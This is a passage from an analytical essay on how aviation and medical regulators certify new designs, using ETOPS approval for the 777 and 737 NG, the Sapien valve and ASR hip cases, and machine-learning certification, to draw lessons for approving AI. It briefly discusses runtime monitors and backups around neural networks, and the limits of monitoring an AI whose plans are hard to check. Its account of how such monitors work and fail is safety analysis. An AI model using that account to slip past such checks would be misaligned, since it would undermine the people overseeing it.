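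A shutdown rate is much easier to measure than a crash rate. At the 180-minute limit, 250,000 engine-hours would include about five shutdowns, which is enough for a rough estimate. The limit is 20,000 times less demanding than one failure in a billion hours. If testing can replace service in establishing any part of an airliner's reliability, the shutdown rate should be one of the easier parts.

### The 777's test programme

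Boeing applied to certify the 777 in June 1990 and wanted approval for 180-minute flights at the same time as the type certificate. Collecting the usual record first could have taken two years or more. In 1994 the FAA issued special conditions with five requirements, which it considered an acceptable substitute for service only in combination:

- Engineers had to design the engine installation to prevent shutdowns. Earlier rules had concentrated on making sure that the aircraft could survive one.
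- Boeing had to review the problems that had caused shutdowns and diversions on its earlier aircraft, and show how the new design avoided them.
- One engine of each type had to complete the equivalent of 3,000 flights on the ground. An aircraft fitted with that type then had to make 1,000 flights that imitated airline service.
- Failures during testing had to be similar in kind and frequency to those on aircraft that already had 180-minute approval.
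- Boeing had to track and correct problems during testing and for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours of airline service.

The last requirement kept the old method's 250,000 hours, but the FAA would now collect much of that experience after approval, with passengers on board. Boeing also had to run a test engine on the ground so that it always had more use than any engine in service and would show wear first. Fatigue rigs serve the same purpose for airframes.

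Two of the seven commenters on the draft opposed 180-minute approval without any time in service. One proposed starting at 120 minutes and moving to 180 after 20,000 engine-hours, or 50,000 if the engine used new technology. Another commenter objected that no test programme could demonstrate such low shutdown rates with enough confidence. The FAA agreed with the statistical point and left a required shutdown rate out of the conditions.

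The numbers support the objection. If the 1,000 flights averaged two hours, they would total 4,000 engine-hours across the two engines. An engine type that shut down ten times as often as the 180-minute limit allowed would still have about a 45% chance of completing those hours without a shutdown.

The FAA answered that, in its experience, most unreliability came from basic mistakes in design or manufacturing, which thorough testing could find, rather than from random failures. It chose 3,000 cycles because 99% of the problems that had caused shutdowns on earlier ETOPS aircraft had appeared within that many cycles. It had also noticed that aircraft with few design problems during certification tended to have few in service.

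The FAA approved the first version of the 777, with Pratt & Whitney engines, on 30 May 1995, about a week before United Airlines began flying it between London and Washington. FlightGlobal reported that European regulators were set to allow only 120 minutes. The FAA and the European regulators presumably had much the same evidence, so they must have disagreed about how much of a service record that evidence could replace.

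### How the 777 and the 737 Next Generation fared

The 777's engines did well in service. Each of the three types went at least its first year without an in-flight shutdown. The FAA later published their highest shutdown rates in the Federal Register (2003).

| 777 engine | 180-minute approval | Highest rate per 1,000 engine-hours (limit 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Pratt & Whitney PW4000 | May 1995 | 0.018, October 1996 |
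| General Electric GE90 | October 1996 | 0.021, July 1998 |
| Rolls-Royce Trent | October 1996 | 0.016, December 1997 |

The GE90 exceeded the limit slightly for one month. The FAA also lists 24 engine problems between October 1995 and November 1998, and labels eight of them in-flight shutdowns. Some were maintenance errors. A plastic shipping cap left in an oil line caused one shutdown, and overtightened oil filter bolts caused another. Others were faults in parts, such as a failed bearing and a cracked gearbox housing. The FAA worried for two years that its new process had failed, because several of the problems that didn't cause shutdowns could have done so in slightly different circumstances. Boeing and the engine makers used the tracking system to correct problems before they recurred too often.

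The FAA then reviewed the 3,000-cycle ground tests and found that a more thorough inspection after them could have revealed most of the early failures. Inspectors had taken the engines apart and recorded the condition of the parts that later failed, but they treated it as a minor deviation from normal and were not required to work out how it might get worse. A closer look at those parts would probably have helped more than running more cycles.

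The 1,000 flights also represented ocean crossings poorly, as only 91 lasted two hours or more. The FAA had wanted many take-offs and climbs, when engines are most likely to fail. But some faults, such as trapped water freezing, may appear only after hours at high altitude. In 2003 the agency dropped the fixed number of flights for new versions of the 777 and asked instead for long flights in varied conditions, including diversions on one engine. It also required full inspections afterwards. It said the flights would now demonstrate the aircraft's capability rather than its reliability.

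The agency changed its mind partly because of the 737 Next Generation, the family of 737s that came before the MAX. Boeing followed much of the 777 programme but left out the 1,000 flights, and the FAA agreed to consider 120-minute approval after only 15,000 engine-hours of service. The tests found no significant design problems in the engines. The first model entered service in December 1997 and reached 15,000 engine-hours the following April without a shutdown.

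The first shutdown came on 9 May 1998, while the FAA was still assessing the aircraft. Five more followed by the end of July, and the six shutdowns had three different causes. The rate peaked at 0.085 per 1,000 hours, above the 120-minute limit of 0.05. Boeing and the engine maker corrected the faults, and the FAA approved the aircraft about a year after it entered service, when the fleet had more than 300,000 engine-hours. If the agency had decided a few weeks sooner, it would have approved an aircraft that was about to break the limit.

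The fleet had flown about 30,000 engine-hours before that first shutdown, so the FAA doubted that another 1,000 test flights would have found the faults. It concluded that serious failures in testing can show that an aircraft isn't ready, but their absence can't show that it is. The case is also a problem for Downer's argument, because the 737 Next Generation was derived from an aircraft with what the FAA called exceptional reliability, and that record didn't predict the first few months. A good record may predict a derivative's eventual reliability better than its reliability at the start.

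The 737 also showed that experience can accumulate too quickly. Airlines were adding aircraft so fast that new problems appeared before engineers had fixed the old ones. The same could happen with an AI model that millions of people start using at once. The FAA suggested that waiting for the 250,000 hours might be cheaper for the manufacturer of an aircraft built at such a high rate.

### Whose history the 777 relied on

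The 777's success supports Downer more than it first seems to, because the programme used the service history of earlier aircraft in place of the 777's own. Boeing knew which faults to look for because earlier aircraft had had them. The FAA knew how long to run the engines because it had records of when earlier engines had failed, and it based its standard for an acceptable number of failures on aircraft already in service. The programme also included close monitoring of the new aircraft afterwards.

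In 1994, one commenter warned that lessons from old designs stop applying once a new design is different enough. The FAA accepted this but saw no need to change the conditions. The commenter also asked how much service a completely new design with new technology should need. The FAA declined to set a figure, replying that some general lessons would still apply, such as designing connectors so that nobody can plug them into the wrong place. It also required tests of any technology new to the manufacturer. General lessons are very useful to a good tester, but they are a much weaker guide than a list of the exact parts that failed last time.

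Testing can save time even if Downer is right. Boeing got its approval just under five years after applying, and airlines could fly the 777 on long ocean routes from the start. The FAA wrote the early method into its general rules in 2007. Its current rules still let manufacturers use a service record, that method or a mixture of the two.

Regulators also continued to extend their trust in steps. By 2011, Boeing was offering the 777 with ETOPS approval for up to 330 minutes, and its twin-engine jets had made more than 7 million ETOPS flights since 1985. Even so, AIN's *Boeing To Offer up to 330-Minute ETOPS on 777* (2011) reported that an airline had to fly 240-minute routes for a year before it could fly 330-minute ones.

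### Prototype tests and the 787

Jack Devanney, an engineer who founded a reactor company, draws nearly the opposite lesson from aviation. He argues that the FAA has let air travel flourish partly because it tests full-scale prototypes against fixed criteria known in advance. He wants the NRC to similarly put a prototype reactor through a loss of coolant, a power failure and a simulated earthquake, and license the design if it passes. He also rejects the idea that aircraft designers are cautious, citing fuselage skins about as thick as a toothpick and engines that run at 1,700°C.

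Full-scale tests would answer some of Downer's doubts about reactors, because engineers would no longer have to infer from a quarter-height model how a real plant behaves when a pipe breaks. But the tests would cover only the accidents their designers chose. The 737 MAX also made full-scale test flights, and they didn't expose the danger of MCAS. The 737 Next Generation is stronger evidence against relying on a pass or fail result, because it passed its tests and flew for months before the shutdowns began.

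Devanney doubts that FAA regulation has done much for safety. He gives more weight to manufacturers' fear that an unsafe product will ruin them, as one ruined de Havilland. His examples of daring design are compatible with Downer's view, because engineers can make the skin a little thinner or run the engines a little hotter with each generation while keeping the same basic aircraft.

The Boeing 787 is harder for Downer to explain. It entered service in 2011 as the first large airliner with a fuselage and wings made mainly of composites, and its structure has not caused a fatal crash. Downer cites research by Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi, who found that many aviation engineers saw the move to composites as radical. If those engineers were right, Boeing made a large change to the basic airliner and successfully predicted the result from tests and models.

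Downer replies that the composite material was not really new, since military aircraft had used it for decades, and that the engineers' reaction shows how conservative they are. He has a point, because the 777 already had a composite fin and horizontal tail, which gave Boeing years of airline experience with large composite parts before it built a whole fuselage from them. Downer (2024) returns to composites and Concorde in a chapter of *Rational Accidents* on the caveats to design stability.

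But his reply makes the theory difficult to test. If innovations that work are classed afterwards as small steps, and those that fail as large ones, design stability can explain any outcome. Downer would need a way to measure how new a design is before anyone knows how it performed. He also describes military aircraft as orders of magnitude less reliable than airliners, so their record can show that composites survive hard use, but not that they are anywhere near as reliable as an airliner needs.

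## Heart valves and hip implants: two routes to device approval

Medical devices show more directly what can happen when a regulator relies on an older design. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most new devices because they resemble one already on the market. For the riskiest devices, it normally wants a study in patients first. The Sapien heart valve went through such a study, and the FDA approved it almost four and a half years after the first patient joined. The FDA cleared the DePuy ASR hip because it resembled older hips, and its maker recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation.

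### Device classes and routes

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I includes elastic bandages, Class II includes most infusion pumps, and Class III includes heart valves. It exempts many of the simplest devices from review. A company with any other device usually takes one of three routes, which the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* describes:

- **510(k) clearance.** The company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed one, called the predicate. The name comes from a section of the law.
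- **De Novo classification.** This is for a new type of device that has no predicate but whose risks the FDA can control with general rules and, if necessary, special ones. Later devices can then use it as a predicate.
- **Premarket approval.** This is the strictest route, and Class III devices normally need it. The company must provide scientific evidence giving reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use.

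The consultancy Emergo by UL counted roughly 3,238 clearances in 2025, compared with 27 De Novo classifications and 41 premarket approvals. The FDA has authorised more than 1,300 AI-enabled devices.

A 510(k) clearance establishes much less than a premarket approval. It means the new device is about as safe and effective as the predicate, which is reassuring only if someone has checked that the predicate is safe and effective.

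### Review times

By law, the FDA should decide on a premarket approval application within 180 days, according to RegDesk, a regulatory software company. The agency also agrees to targets with the industry in return for fees. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* measures these targets in "FDA days", which exclude the time a company spends answering the agency's questions.

The averages in the table come from the FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026) and cover applications the FDA received in fiscal year 2024. The premarket approval figures include applications for major changes to approved devices. A panel is a meeting of outside advisers.

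| Route | Target (FDA days) | FDA days | Company days | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 90 | 75 | 69 | 144 |
| De Novo | 150 | 121 | 126 | 248 |
| Premarket approval, no panel | 180 | 171 | 149 | 320 |
| Premarket approval with panel (two cases) | 320 | 284 | 218 | 502 |

Companies account for nearly half of the total time, so faster reviewers could save only part of it. The number of FDA days is also a poor measure of how hard each device was to judge. For premarket approvals without a panel, the middle 60% of decisions took 175 to 180 FDA days. Reviewers evidently work to the deadline, so a forecast based on these figures would mostly reflect where that deadline was set.

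The newest figures understate how long approval takes because the slowest applications are still undecided. For applications received in fiscal 2025, the average time for a premarket approval without a panel was 240 days as of the end of June 2026, but 13 of the 86 applications were still waiting for a decision.

A decision is also not always an approval. The FDA granted only 29 of the 72 De Novo requests it accepted in fiscal 2024. For premarket approvals, the FDA's own count treats a "not approvable" letter as a decision, although the company can amend its application and try again. MedTech Dive (2026) instead counted devices approved in the first half of 2026 and reported a much longer average of about 599 days, raised by a few very slow cases.

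These totals exclude the work before the application. A company usually tests a high-risk device on the bench, then in animals, then in people, and this testing may take years.

### The Sapien valve and the PARTNER trial

The Sapien treats aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. About half of untreated patients die within two years of their first symptoms. Surgeons can open the chest and replace the valve, but at least 30% of patients with severe symptoms don't have the operation, often because they are too old or ill. The Sapien is made of cow tissue in a steel frame. Doctors crimp it onto a balloon, thread it up through an artery in the leg and expand it inside the diseased valve.

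Doctors first implanted an aortic valve through a catheter in 2002. By 2010 the procedure had spread around the world, but every study of it had followed patients who received a valve, without a comparison group. *Transcatheter Aortic-Valve Implantation for Aortic Stenosis in Patients Who Cannot Undergo Surgery* (Leon, Smith and colleagues, 2010) reported the first randomised results, from the PARTNER trial.

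At least two surgeons had to agree that each patient was unsuitable for surgery. A computer then assigned 179 patients to the new valve and 179 to standard care, which usually included stretching the old valve with a balloon. The main measure was death from any cause, and the investigators followed everyone for at least a year.

| Outcome | Sapien | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 5.0% | 2.8% |
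| Death within one year | 30.7% | 50.7% |
| Major stroke within 30 days | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| Major stroke within one year | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Major damage to blood vessels within 30 days | 16.2% | 1.1% |
| Survivors with mild or no symptoms at one year | 74.8% | 42.0% |

The valve prevented about one death in the first year for every five patients who received it. Edwards Lifesciences, which makes the Sapien, funded and helped design the trial, but an independent committee judged the serious complications, and death is hard to misjudge. The standard-care group was somewhat sicker by chance. For example, 53% had chronic lung disease, compared with 41% of the valve group. This imbalance probably explains little of the 20-point difference in deaths.

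Edwards applied for approval in late 2010, and an FDA panel met in July 2011. The FDA approved the valve on 2 November 2011, but only for patients who could not have open-heart surgery, as Journal Watch's *Sapien Transcatheter Aortic Heart Valve Gains FDA Approval* (2011) reported.

### The minimum time that follow-up sets

| Stage | Dates | Length | What might shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | May 2007 to March 2009 | 22 months | More hospitals |
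| Following the last patient for a year | March 2009 to March 2010 | 12 months | Nothing |
| Analysis and publication | March to September 2010 | 6 months | More analysts |
| Application and FDA review | September 2010 to November 2011 | 13 months | More reviewers |

The 21 hospitals together enrolled about 16 patients a month. Twice as many hospitals might have doubled that rate, but even if all 358 patients had joined on the same day, the one-year results would still have taken a year.

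Earlier results could have been misleading. After 30 days, nine patients in the valve group and five in the other group had died. The difference could have been due to chance, but the procedure itself is dangerous and the benefit comes later. By six months, 138 patients in the valve group were alive and still in the trial, compared with 121 in the other group. A much larger trial that stopped after 30 days might have led researchers to conclude confidently that the valve increased deaths.

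Testing many copies of an AI model at once is like enrolling more patients in a trial. It doesn't shorten the wait for harm that takes a year to appear, such as damage an AI's advice might do to a company or an economy.

Bench tests can shorten some of the wait. A heart valve opens and closes nearly 40 million times a year, and a machine that cycles it 15 times a second can put five years of wear on it in about five months. But the machine can't show how a living body will react to the valve over those five years. Leon and colleagues found no deterioration after a year and said that judging durability would need longer follow-up.

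The FDA approved the valve without waiting for that follow-up, but required Edwards to keep following patients afterward. The patients' average age was 83, and half of those without the valve died within a year, so proof that it lasted ten years would have come too late for nearly all of them.

Europe approved the Sapien valve about four years before the United States, according to MD+DI's *What a Difference Four Years Makes* (2011). At the time, European rules did not require a company to prove that a device improved patients' health. The American delay led to deaths, because the valve turned out to work. Nobody could have known this from the earlier studies, and the same European system also let the ASR hip onto the market early.

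The trial's evidence applied only to patients like those in it. Leon and colleagues warned against extending the results to people who could have surgery, a much better alternative than the trial's patients had. PARTNER separately studied nearly 700 such people, all at high risk from surgery. After a year, 24.2% of those with the new valve had died, compared with 26.8% after surgery (NEJM Clinician), a difference too small to show that either was better. The FDA extended approval to patients at above-average surgical risk in October 2012 (Medical Xpress, *Approval expanded for sapien artificial heart valve*, 2012), but did not include low-risk patients until 2019. The device was much the same for each group, but the FDA wanted new evidence because the patients and the alternative treatment were different.

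### Accepting known harm

The FDA approved the Sapien valve knowing that one patient in 20 had suffered a major stroke within a month. It compares a device's benefits with its harms, and without the valve these patients had a 50% chance of dying within a year. Aviation regulators apply their one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failures regardless of what alternatives passengers have.

Some of the AI arguments are closer to the medical standard. Yudkowsky's careful project needs only a better than 25% chance of success, which makes sense only if he thinks the alternative is worse. The PARTNER trial measured the alternative by following 179 people who didn't get the valve. But a developer deciding whether to let an AI take a single irreversible action has no comparison group, so it would have to estimate how bad the alternative is, and may find it easy to exaggerate if it wants to go ahead.

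### The ASR hip and its 95 ancestors

An artificial hip has a ball, which replaces the top of the thigh bone, and a cup in the pelvis. In many conventional hips the cup has a plastic lining, which wears out. Manufacturers hoped that a metal ball in a metal cup would last longer, especially in younger patients. DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, began selling one such hip, the ASR, outside the United States in 2003. It sold one version, the ASR XL, in the United States from 2005, after 510(k) clearance.

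Metal hips were in Class III, so they would normally have needed premarket approval. But when Congress created the system in 1976, it let some older types of high-risk device keep using the 510(k) route until the FDA required premarket approval for them. The FDA did not require it for these hips until 2016.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the implant's predicates, then the predicates of those predicates, and so on, and found 95 different devices. A company could also claim equivalence to part of an earlier device, so a new hip might combine a cup like one predicate's with a ball like another's, even if no patient had ever received the two together.

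Small changes between successive hip implants add up. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the FDA accepts an implant's ball as equivalent if it is no more than 5% wider than the previous one. After 15 increases of 5%, the ball is about twice as wide as the original. Although each comparison was reasonable, the first implant's record is no longer much evidence about the newest one.

Unlike Downer's design stability, the 510(k) route doesn't require the older design to have a good record, so a manufacturer could copy one that had already failed. Ardaugh and colleagues point out that many predicates had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and that surgeons had stopped using some because of poor results. According to Infection Control Today, even a device its maker has voluntarily recalled can serve as a predicate, unless the FDA ordered its removal or a court found the maker had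 misrepresented it.

An AI developer could build a similar chain by arguing that each new model differs only slightly from the one before. To rely on this argument, the developer would need to compare the newest model with the last one that anybody had tested thoroughly, and to know how that earlier model had performed in use.

The case for taking a risk was also much weaker for the metal hips than for the Sapien heart valve. GeriPal, a medical blog, objected that thousands of patients received the metal hips with little proof that they were safe, when the standard hip already had a proven record.

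### What registries and later studies add

The evidence against the ASR came from joint registries, which record nearly every hip that surgeons implant in a country and every later operation to replace one, called a revision. Australia's registry data showed a problem early, and DePuy withdrew the ASR there in December 2009. In August 2010 the company recalled it worldwide. Data from the registry for England and Wales had shown that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed a revision within five years. The rate was about 12% for the ASR's other version, which covers the patient's own bone with a metal cap. The British benchmark at the time was no more than 10% in ten years.

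In many patients, the metal surfaces had shed tiny particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. Machines that imitate walking can test a hip implant for millions of steps, but manufacturers usually ran them with the cup at a good angle. Surgeons don't always place the cup at that angle, and the ASR wore much faster when they didn't.

Registry data also take a minimum time to collect. DePuy started selling the ASR in 2003, so nobody could have a five-year revision rate for it before 2008. Surgeons kept implanting it in the meantime, and about 93,000 people had one by the recall. If 13% of them needed a revision within five years, surgeons would have to perform about 12,000 more operations. The FAA had a similar worry about the 737 Next Generation.

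Rita Redberg, one of Ardaugh's co-authors, told UCSF (2013) that high-risk devices should go through randomised trials, and warned that even premarket approval doesn't always involve one. But a trial the size of PARTNER, with a year of follow-up, would probably have missed the ASR's problem. The table compares the ASR XL with a hip that just meets the British benchmark, assuming that revisions happen at a steady rate. The last column gives the number of patients needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

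| Follow-up | ASR XL revisions | Benchmark revisions | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.7% | 1% | About 1,000 |
| 5 years | 13% | 5% | About 200 |

With 179 patients in each group, a one-year trial would have had about five revisions in one group and two in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A company could shorten the trial by four years by recruiting five times as many patients, but only if early failures are representative of later ones. If wear takes years to cause failures, a bad hip could look fine even in a huge one-year trial.

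The FDA can order a company to study a device after it goes on sale, for instance if the device stays implanted for more than a year or if its failure would probably have serious consequences. It ordered such studies from makers of metal-on-metal hips on 6 May 2011, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012). That was about nine months after the ASR recall. A registry that already covers every patient can reveal a problem much sooner than a study that begins after the problem appears.

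The balance between early and late checks is still in dispute. In 2026 the FDA and the industry drafted targets for 2028 to 2032 that MedTech Dive describes as similar to the current ones. They allow 285 days in total for premarket approvals and cut the time for 510(k) clearances from 128 days to 112. Patient groups wanted more attention to safety after devices go on sale, according to the Cancer Prevention and Treatment Fund's *Device firms back latest MDUFA deal, while patients want more postmarket safety*. The ASR case supports their position, because a review lasting a few months could not have measured a five-year revision rate.

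## Machine learning already under certification rules

Aviation and medical regulators have both had to decide how to handle machine learning, in which a program learns a task from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Their experience is the closest evidence on how long it takes to approve AI itself, and medicine has moved much faster than aviation. The FDA has authorised more than 1,300 AI-enabled devices, and it took three months to review one that detects an eye disease without a doctor's interpretation. The committee writing aviation's main standard for machine learning began work in 2019 and still has only a draft.

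### Why a trained network fits DO-178C badly

A neural network is mostly a long series of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers it multiplies by, until its outputs match a set of examples. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, training breaks the links between requirements and code that DO-178C depends on. A designer can still require a network to recognise runway signs, but can't derive a detailed requirement explaining why one weight is 0.31 and not 0.29. The weights are in effect the detailed requirements, and nobody can check those by reading them.

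Structural coverage doesn't help much either. In an ordinary program, a test may leave some branches unused, so the developer can see that something is missing. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a neural network uses all its neurons to some degree on every input, so a single test can give 100% coverage. For example, if a tiny program multiplies the aircraft's speed by one weight and adds another, one test runs the whole program even if the weights are wildly wrong.

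DO-178C can still cover part of the work. The FAA separates the trained model, which is a mathematical function, from the software that calculates it. That software is ordinary, so developers can check in the usual way that the aircraft's computer calculates the function correctly, though this doesn't show that the function is the right one. The check matters because developers train networks on powerful computers and then move them to much smaller ones, which can introduce errors.

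To fill that gap, the FAA and NASA have worked with industry on three "overarching properties". Intent means the written description of the behaviour matches what people want. Correctness means the system does what the description requires. Innocuity means anything else the system does is harmless. The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. Reviewers who find ordinary code that serves no requirement can have it removed, but behaviour that a network learned by accident is spread across its weights. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) applied the three properties to a network that identifies lights plugged into an aircraft.

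### Learned and learning AI

The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which developers freeze after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing while in use. Developers can check a learned system before it enters service, then monitor it like any other equipment. They may also collect data in service and train a better version, but they have to show that each new version is safe. The FAA notes that this limits how often they can update the system.

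A system that keeps learning has no final version to check, so its developer would have to show that the learning process stays safe. The FAA treats this problem as a research topic and a lower priority. In 2024 it expected the research to remain at an early stage for more than three years.

Even for learned AI, the FAA thought that internationally agreed methods for highly critical systems "might be possible in three to five years" with focused research. That would be between mid-2027 and mid-2029, and a manufacturer would then have to apply the methods to a real product. Most of the certification times in earlier sections are measured from a point when regulators already knew roughly what evidence to ask for. The first developer to seek approval for a powerful AI may also have to wait for the methods to be developed.

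### The rules since 2019

Europe has focused on writing general rules first, while the FAA has preferred to learn from individual projects. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body, are writing a single standard for both, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | SAE International and EUROCAE form a joint committee |
| 2020 | EASA publishes its first AI roadmap |
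| April 2021 | The committee publishes its account of the gaps in existing standards |
| March 2024 | EASA extends its guidance to AI that cooperates with people |
| April 2025 | The first ballot on the draft standard closes, with about 1,800 comments |
| November 2025 | EASA publishes its first proposed AI rules |
| March 2026 | Public comments on those rules close |
| June 2026 | EASA publishes draft guidance on advanced automation; the committee's original target date for the standard |
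| 31 December 2026 | Current target date for the standard |

The committee gave the June target in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The new target comes from EUROCAE's *WG-114*, which still lists the standard as a draft and schedules its supporting documents for mid-2027. The group's first report was also late. It was due within six months but took at least a year.

EASA wrote its proposed rules in response to the EU's AI Act. They set general requirements for AI that assists or cooperates with people. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue a second proposal in 2026, which would apply those requirements to particular parts of aviation. By September, EASA had not yet responded to comments on the first proposal, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). The June guidance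 goes further, and EASA says it covers operations in which the human user may not be present.

The first edition of the joint standard is much narrower. It covers only frozen models that learned from labelled examples, and only up to Level C, the level for software whose failure would have a "major" effect. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would also initially exclude machine learning from the stricter Levels A and B. The committee has left reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, to a later edition. Frontier AI developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so their models would fall outside the standard even for an unimportant job on an aircraft.

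Much of this time went to reaching agreement rather than testing. A company checking its own model wouldn't need to answer 1,800 comments. But the committee has spent seven years on the easier cases, and *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems*, published in May 2026, still lists the lack of established guidance as an obstacle to using AI in safety-critical roles.

### Cruise levels and runway signs

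Companies can start before the standard is ready. Collins Aerospace designed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins chose it as a trial because its mistakes would do little harm, which put it at Level D. The company described the network, the conditions it was meant for, its training data and its test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed in a formal issue paper on what evidence would show that the network complied with the rules.

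Researchers at the Technical University of Munich's Institute of Flight System Dynamics took on a harder task, recognising runway signs in camera images. *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications* describes an early version for which they met or justified every Level D objective. On test images not used in training, 99% of the signs it reported were correct.

If about 1% of reported signs were wrong and errors were independent, an aircraft that reported 20 signs on its way to the runway would have about an 18% chance of getting at least one wrong. That might be acceptable for a system that assists a pilot who can also see the signs, but not for one that steers the aircraft by itself.

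*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) extended the work to Level C. It added checks designed for machine learning and used architectural mitigation, which means designing a system so that a fault in one part doesn't make the whole system fail. This approach may earn less credit in Europe. Bezzecchi and colleagues say EASA won't lower the level of a machine-learning part just because it sits inside a larger system. According to a survey of the field in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), Level C is about as far as such demonstrations have gone.

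### Surrounding a network with ordinary software

Another form of architectural mitigation surrounds the network with software that engineers can certify in the usual way. A simple monitor checks each output and switches to a backup if the output is unsafe. For example, a network might choose an efficient descent path while the monitor checks only that the path stays clear of the ground. The network could then be wrong often without endangering the aircraft, and most of the certification effort would go into the monitor and the backup.

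The FAA asks why the backup in this arrangement isn't the main system if it is guaranteed to be safe. A reasonable answer is that the backup may be safe but not very useful, such as one that always climbs away from the ground. The developer still has to show that the monitor recognises every dangerous output in time. This is much easier when the monitor checks height above the ground than when it checks a plan to restructure a power grid, which it might need to understand as well as the AI does.

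Christensen and colleagues studied a stricter version for collision avoidance. New collision-avoidance systems store the best advice for each encounter in a precomputed table. The raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, whereas a recent flight computer may have half a gigabyte of memory. A neural network can learn to reproduce most of the table in far less space, but it makes mistakes.

The researchers therefore compared the network with every entry in the table and stored a correction wherever it was wrong. In flight, the software would look for a correction first and use the network only if there wasn't one. If the table had a million entries and the network got 97% of them right, the software would need to store only 30,000 corrections for its advice to match the table every time. In tests on simplified systems, this shrank the horizontal part of the table by a factor of almost 1,000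 and the vertical part by a factor of more than ten.

The check covers every entry because engineers already had the right answer for each one. They need a separate argument for values between the listed combinations of distance, angle and other inputs. The check also works only if engineers can list the inputs. A language model that recognises 100,000 word fragments could receive 10⁵⁰ different prompts of ten fragments each, and nobody has a table of correct answers to them.

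Mathematical proof can sometimes replace exhaustive checking. Christensen and colleagues describe a program called Reluplex that proved ten safety properties of early collision-avoidance networks. But the computing it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network.

### The IDx-DR trial

Medical regulators have authorised AI for more consequential decisions. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A clinic worker photographs the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether the patient has more than a mild form of the disease. No doctor has to interpret the images. Patients who test positive see an eye specialist, and those who test negative return for another test in a year.

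Michael Abràmoff, an eye doctor who founded the company that developed the device, published the results of its main trial with colleagues in 2018. They froze the software before the trial and enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Specialists at a separate reading centre graded more detailed images of the same patients' eyes, without seeing the software's answers. The trial produced usable results for 819 people.

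| IDx-DR result | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 173 | 65 |
| Negative | 25 | 556 |

The test detected the disease in 173 of the 198 people who had it, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not, a specificity of 89.5%. The published figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, differ because the researchers corrected for having deliberately recruited extra high-risk patients. Both exceeded the researchers' preset targets of 85% and 82.5%.

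Enrolment took about six months in 2017. The company applied through the De Novo route in January 2018. The FDA had given the device priority as a breakthrough and decided in three months, less than half the recent De Novo average.

The trial was quick mainly because the correct answer was available as soon as the specialists had graded the images, whereas researchers in the Sapien heart valve trial had to wait to learn the outcome. The trial measured agreement with specialists, not whether patients kept their sight, but the FDA could rely on earlier research establishing that finding and treating the disease prevents blindness. A developer can't use the same shortcut for an AI's long-term plan unless experts can reliably tell a good plan from a bad one before anyone carries it out.

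The trial also needed relatively few people because the standard was modest. With 198 patients who had the disease, the researchers could estimate sensitivity to within about five percentage points. That was enough to judge a screening test, but they could learn almost nothing from it about failures that happen once in a million uses.

### Approving updates in advance

A significant change to a device normally requires a new application, which suits machine learning badly because developers want to retrain their models as data accumulates. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes a limited set of future changes and the FDA reviews them along with the original device. The agency's guidance for AI, finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

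- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the results a new version must achieve;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Suppose a company sells an eye test that works with one camera and wants to add another. Its plan might require at least 1,000 images from the new camera, graded by specialists, and sensitivity and specificity no lower than before. If the retrained model passes, the company can release it without another application. The plan doesn't cover a model that fails or one meant to detect a different disease.

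The plan saves review time but not testing time, as the company still has to collect the images and run the tests. It works because the new version does the same job as the old one, so the old tests still apply. Frontier AI developers could similarly agree in advance on tests for small updates. But a new model is often valuable because it can do things its predecessor couldn't, and a plan written for the predecessor wouldn't include tests for those.

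### What the FDA's AI devices do

About three-quarters of the devices on the FDA's list analyse medical images. According to published counts, about 97% of the listed devices came through the 510(k) route. IDx-DR became a predicate, and in 2020 the FDA cleared a competing eye test, EyeArt, by comparison with it. EyeArt had its own clinical trial, but the 510(k) route doesn't always require one. The large total therefore shows that regulators can process many AI products, but it is weak evidence of how thoroughly each one has been validated.

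General-purpose language models have made far less progress through this system. Gary Weissman and colleagues reported in early 2025 that the FDA had not authorised any as a device for supporting clinical decisions, although two popular models readily produced that kind of advice when prompted. The FDA had also not authorised any mental-health devices based on generative AI when its outside advisers met to discuss them in November 2025. The agency has said it will look for ways to mark which devices on its list use language models and other broad models.

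A narrow product can be built on a broad model. In 2025 Aidoc announced FDA clearance for a tool that flags possible rib fractures. Aidoc had built the tool on a model it trained for many kinds of scan. The FDA could judge how well the tool found fractures without judging everything else the underlying model might do.

### What made approval possible

The systems that got furthest have several features in common.

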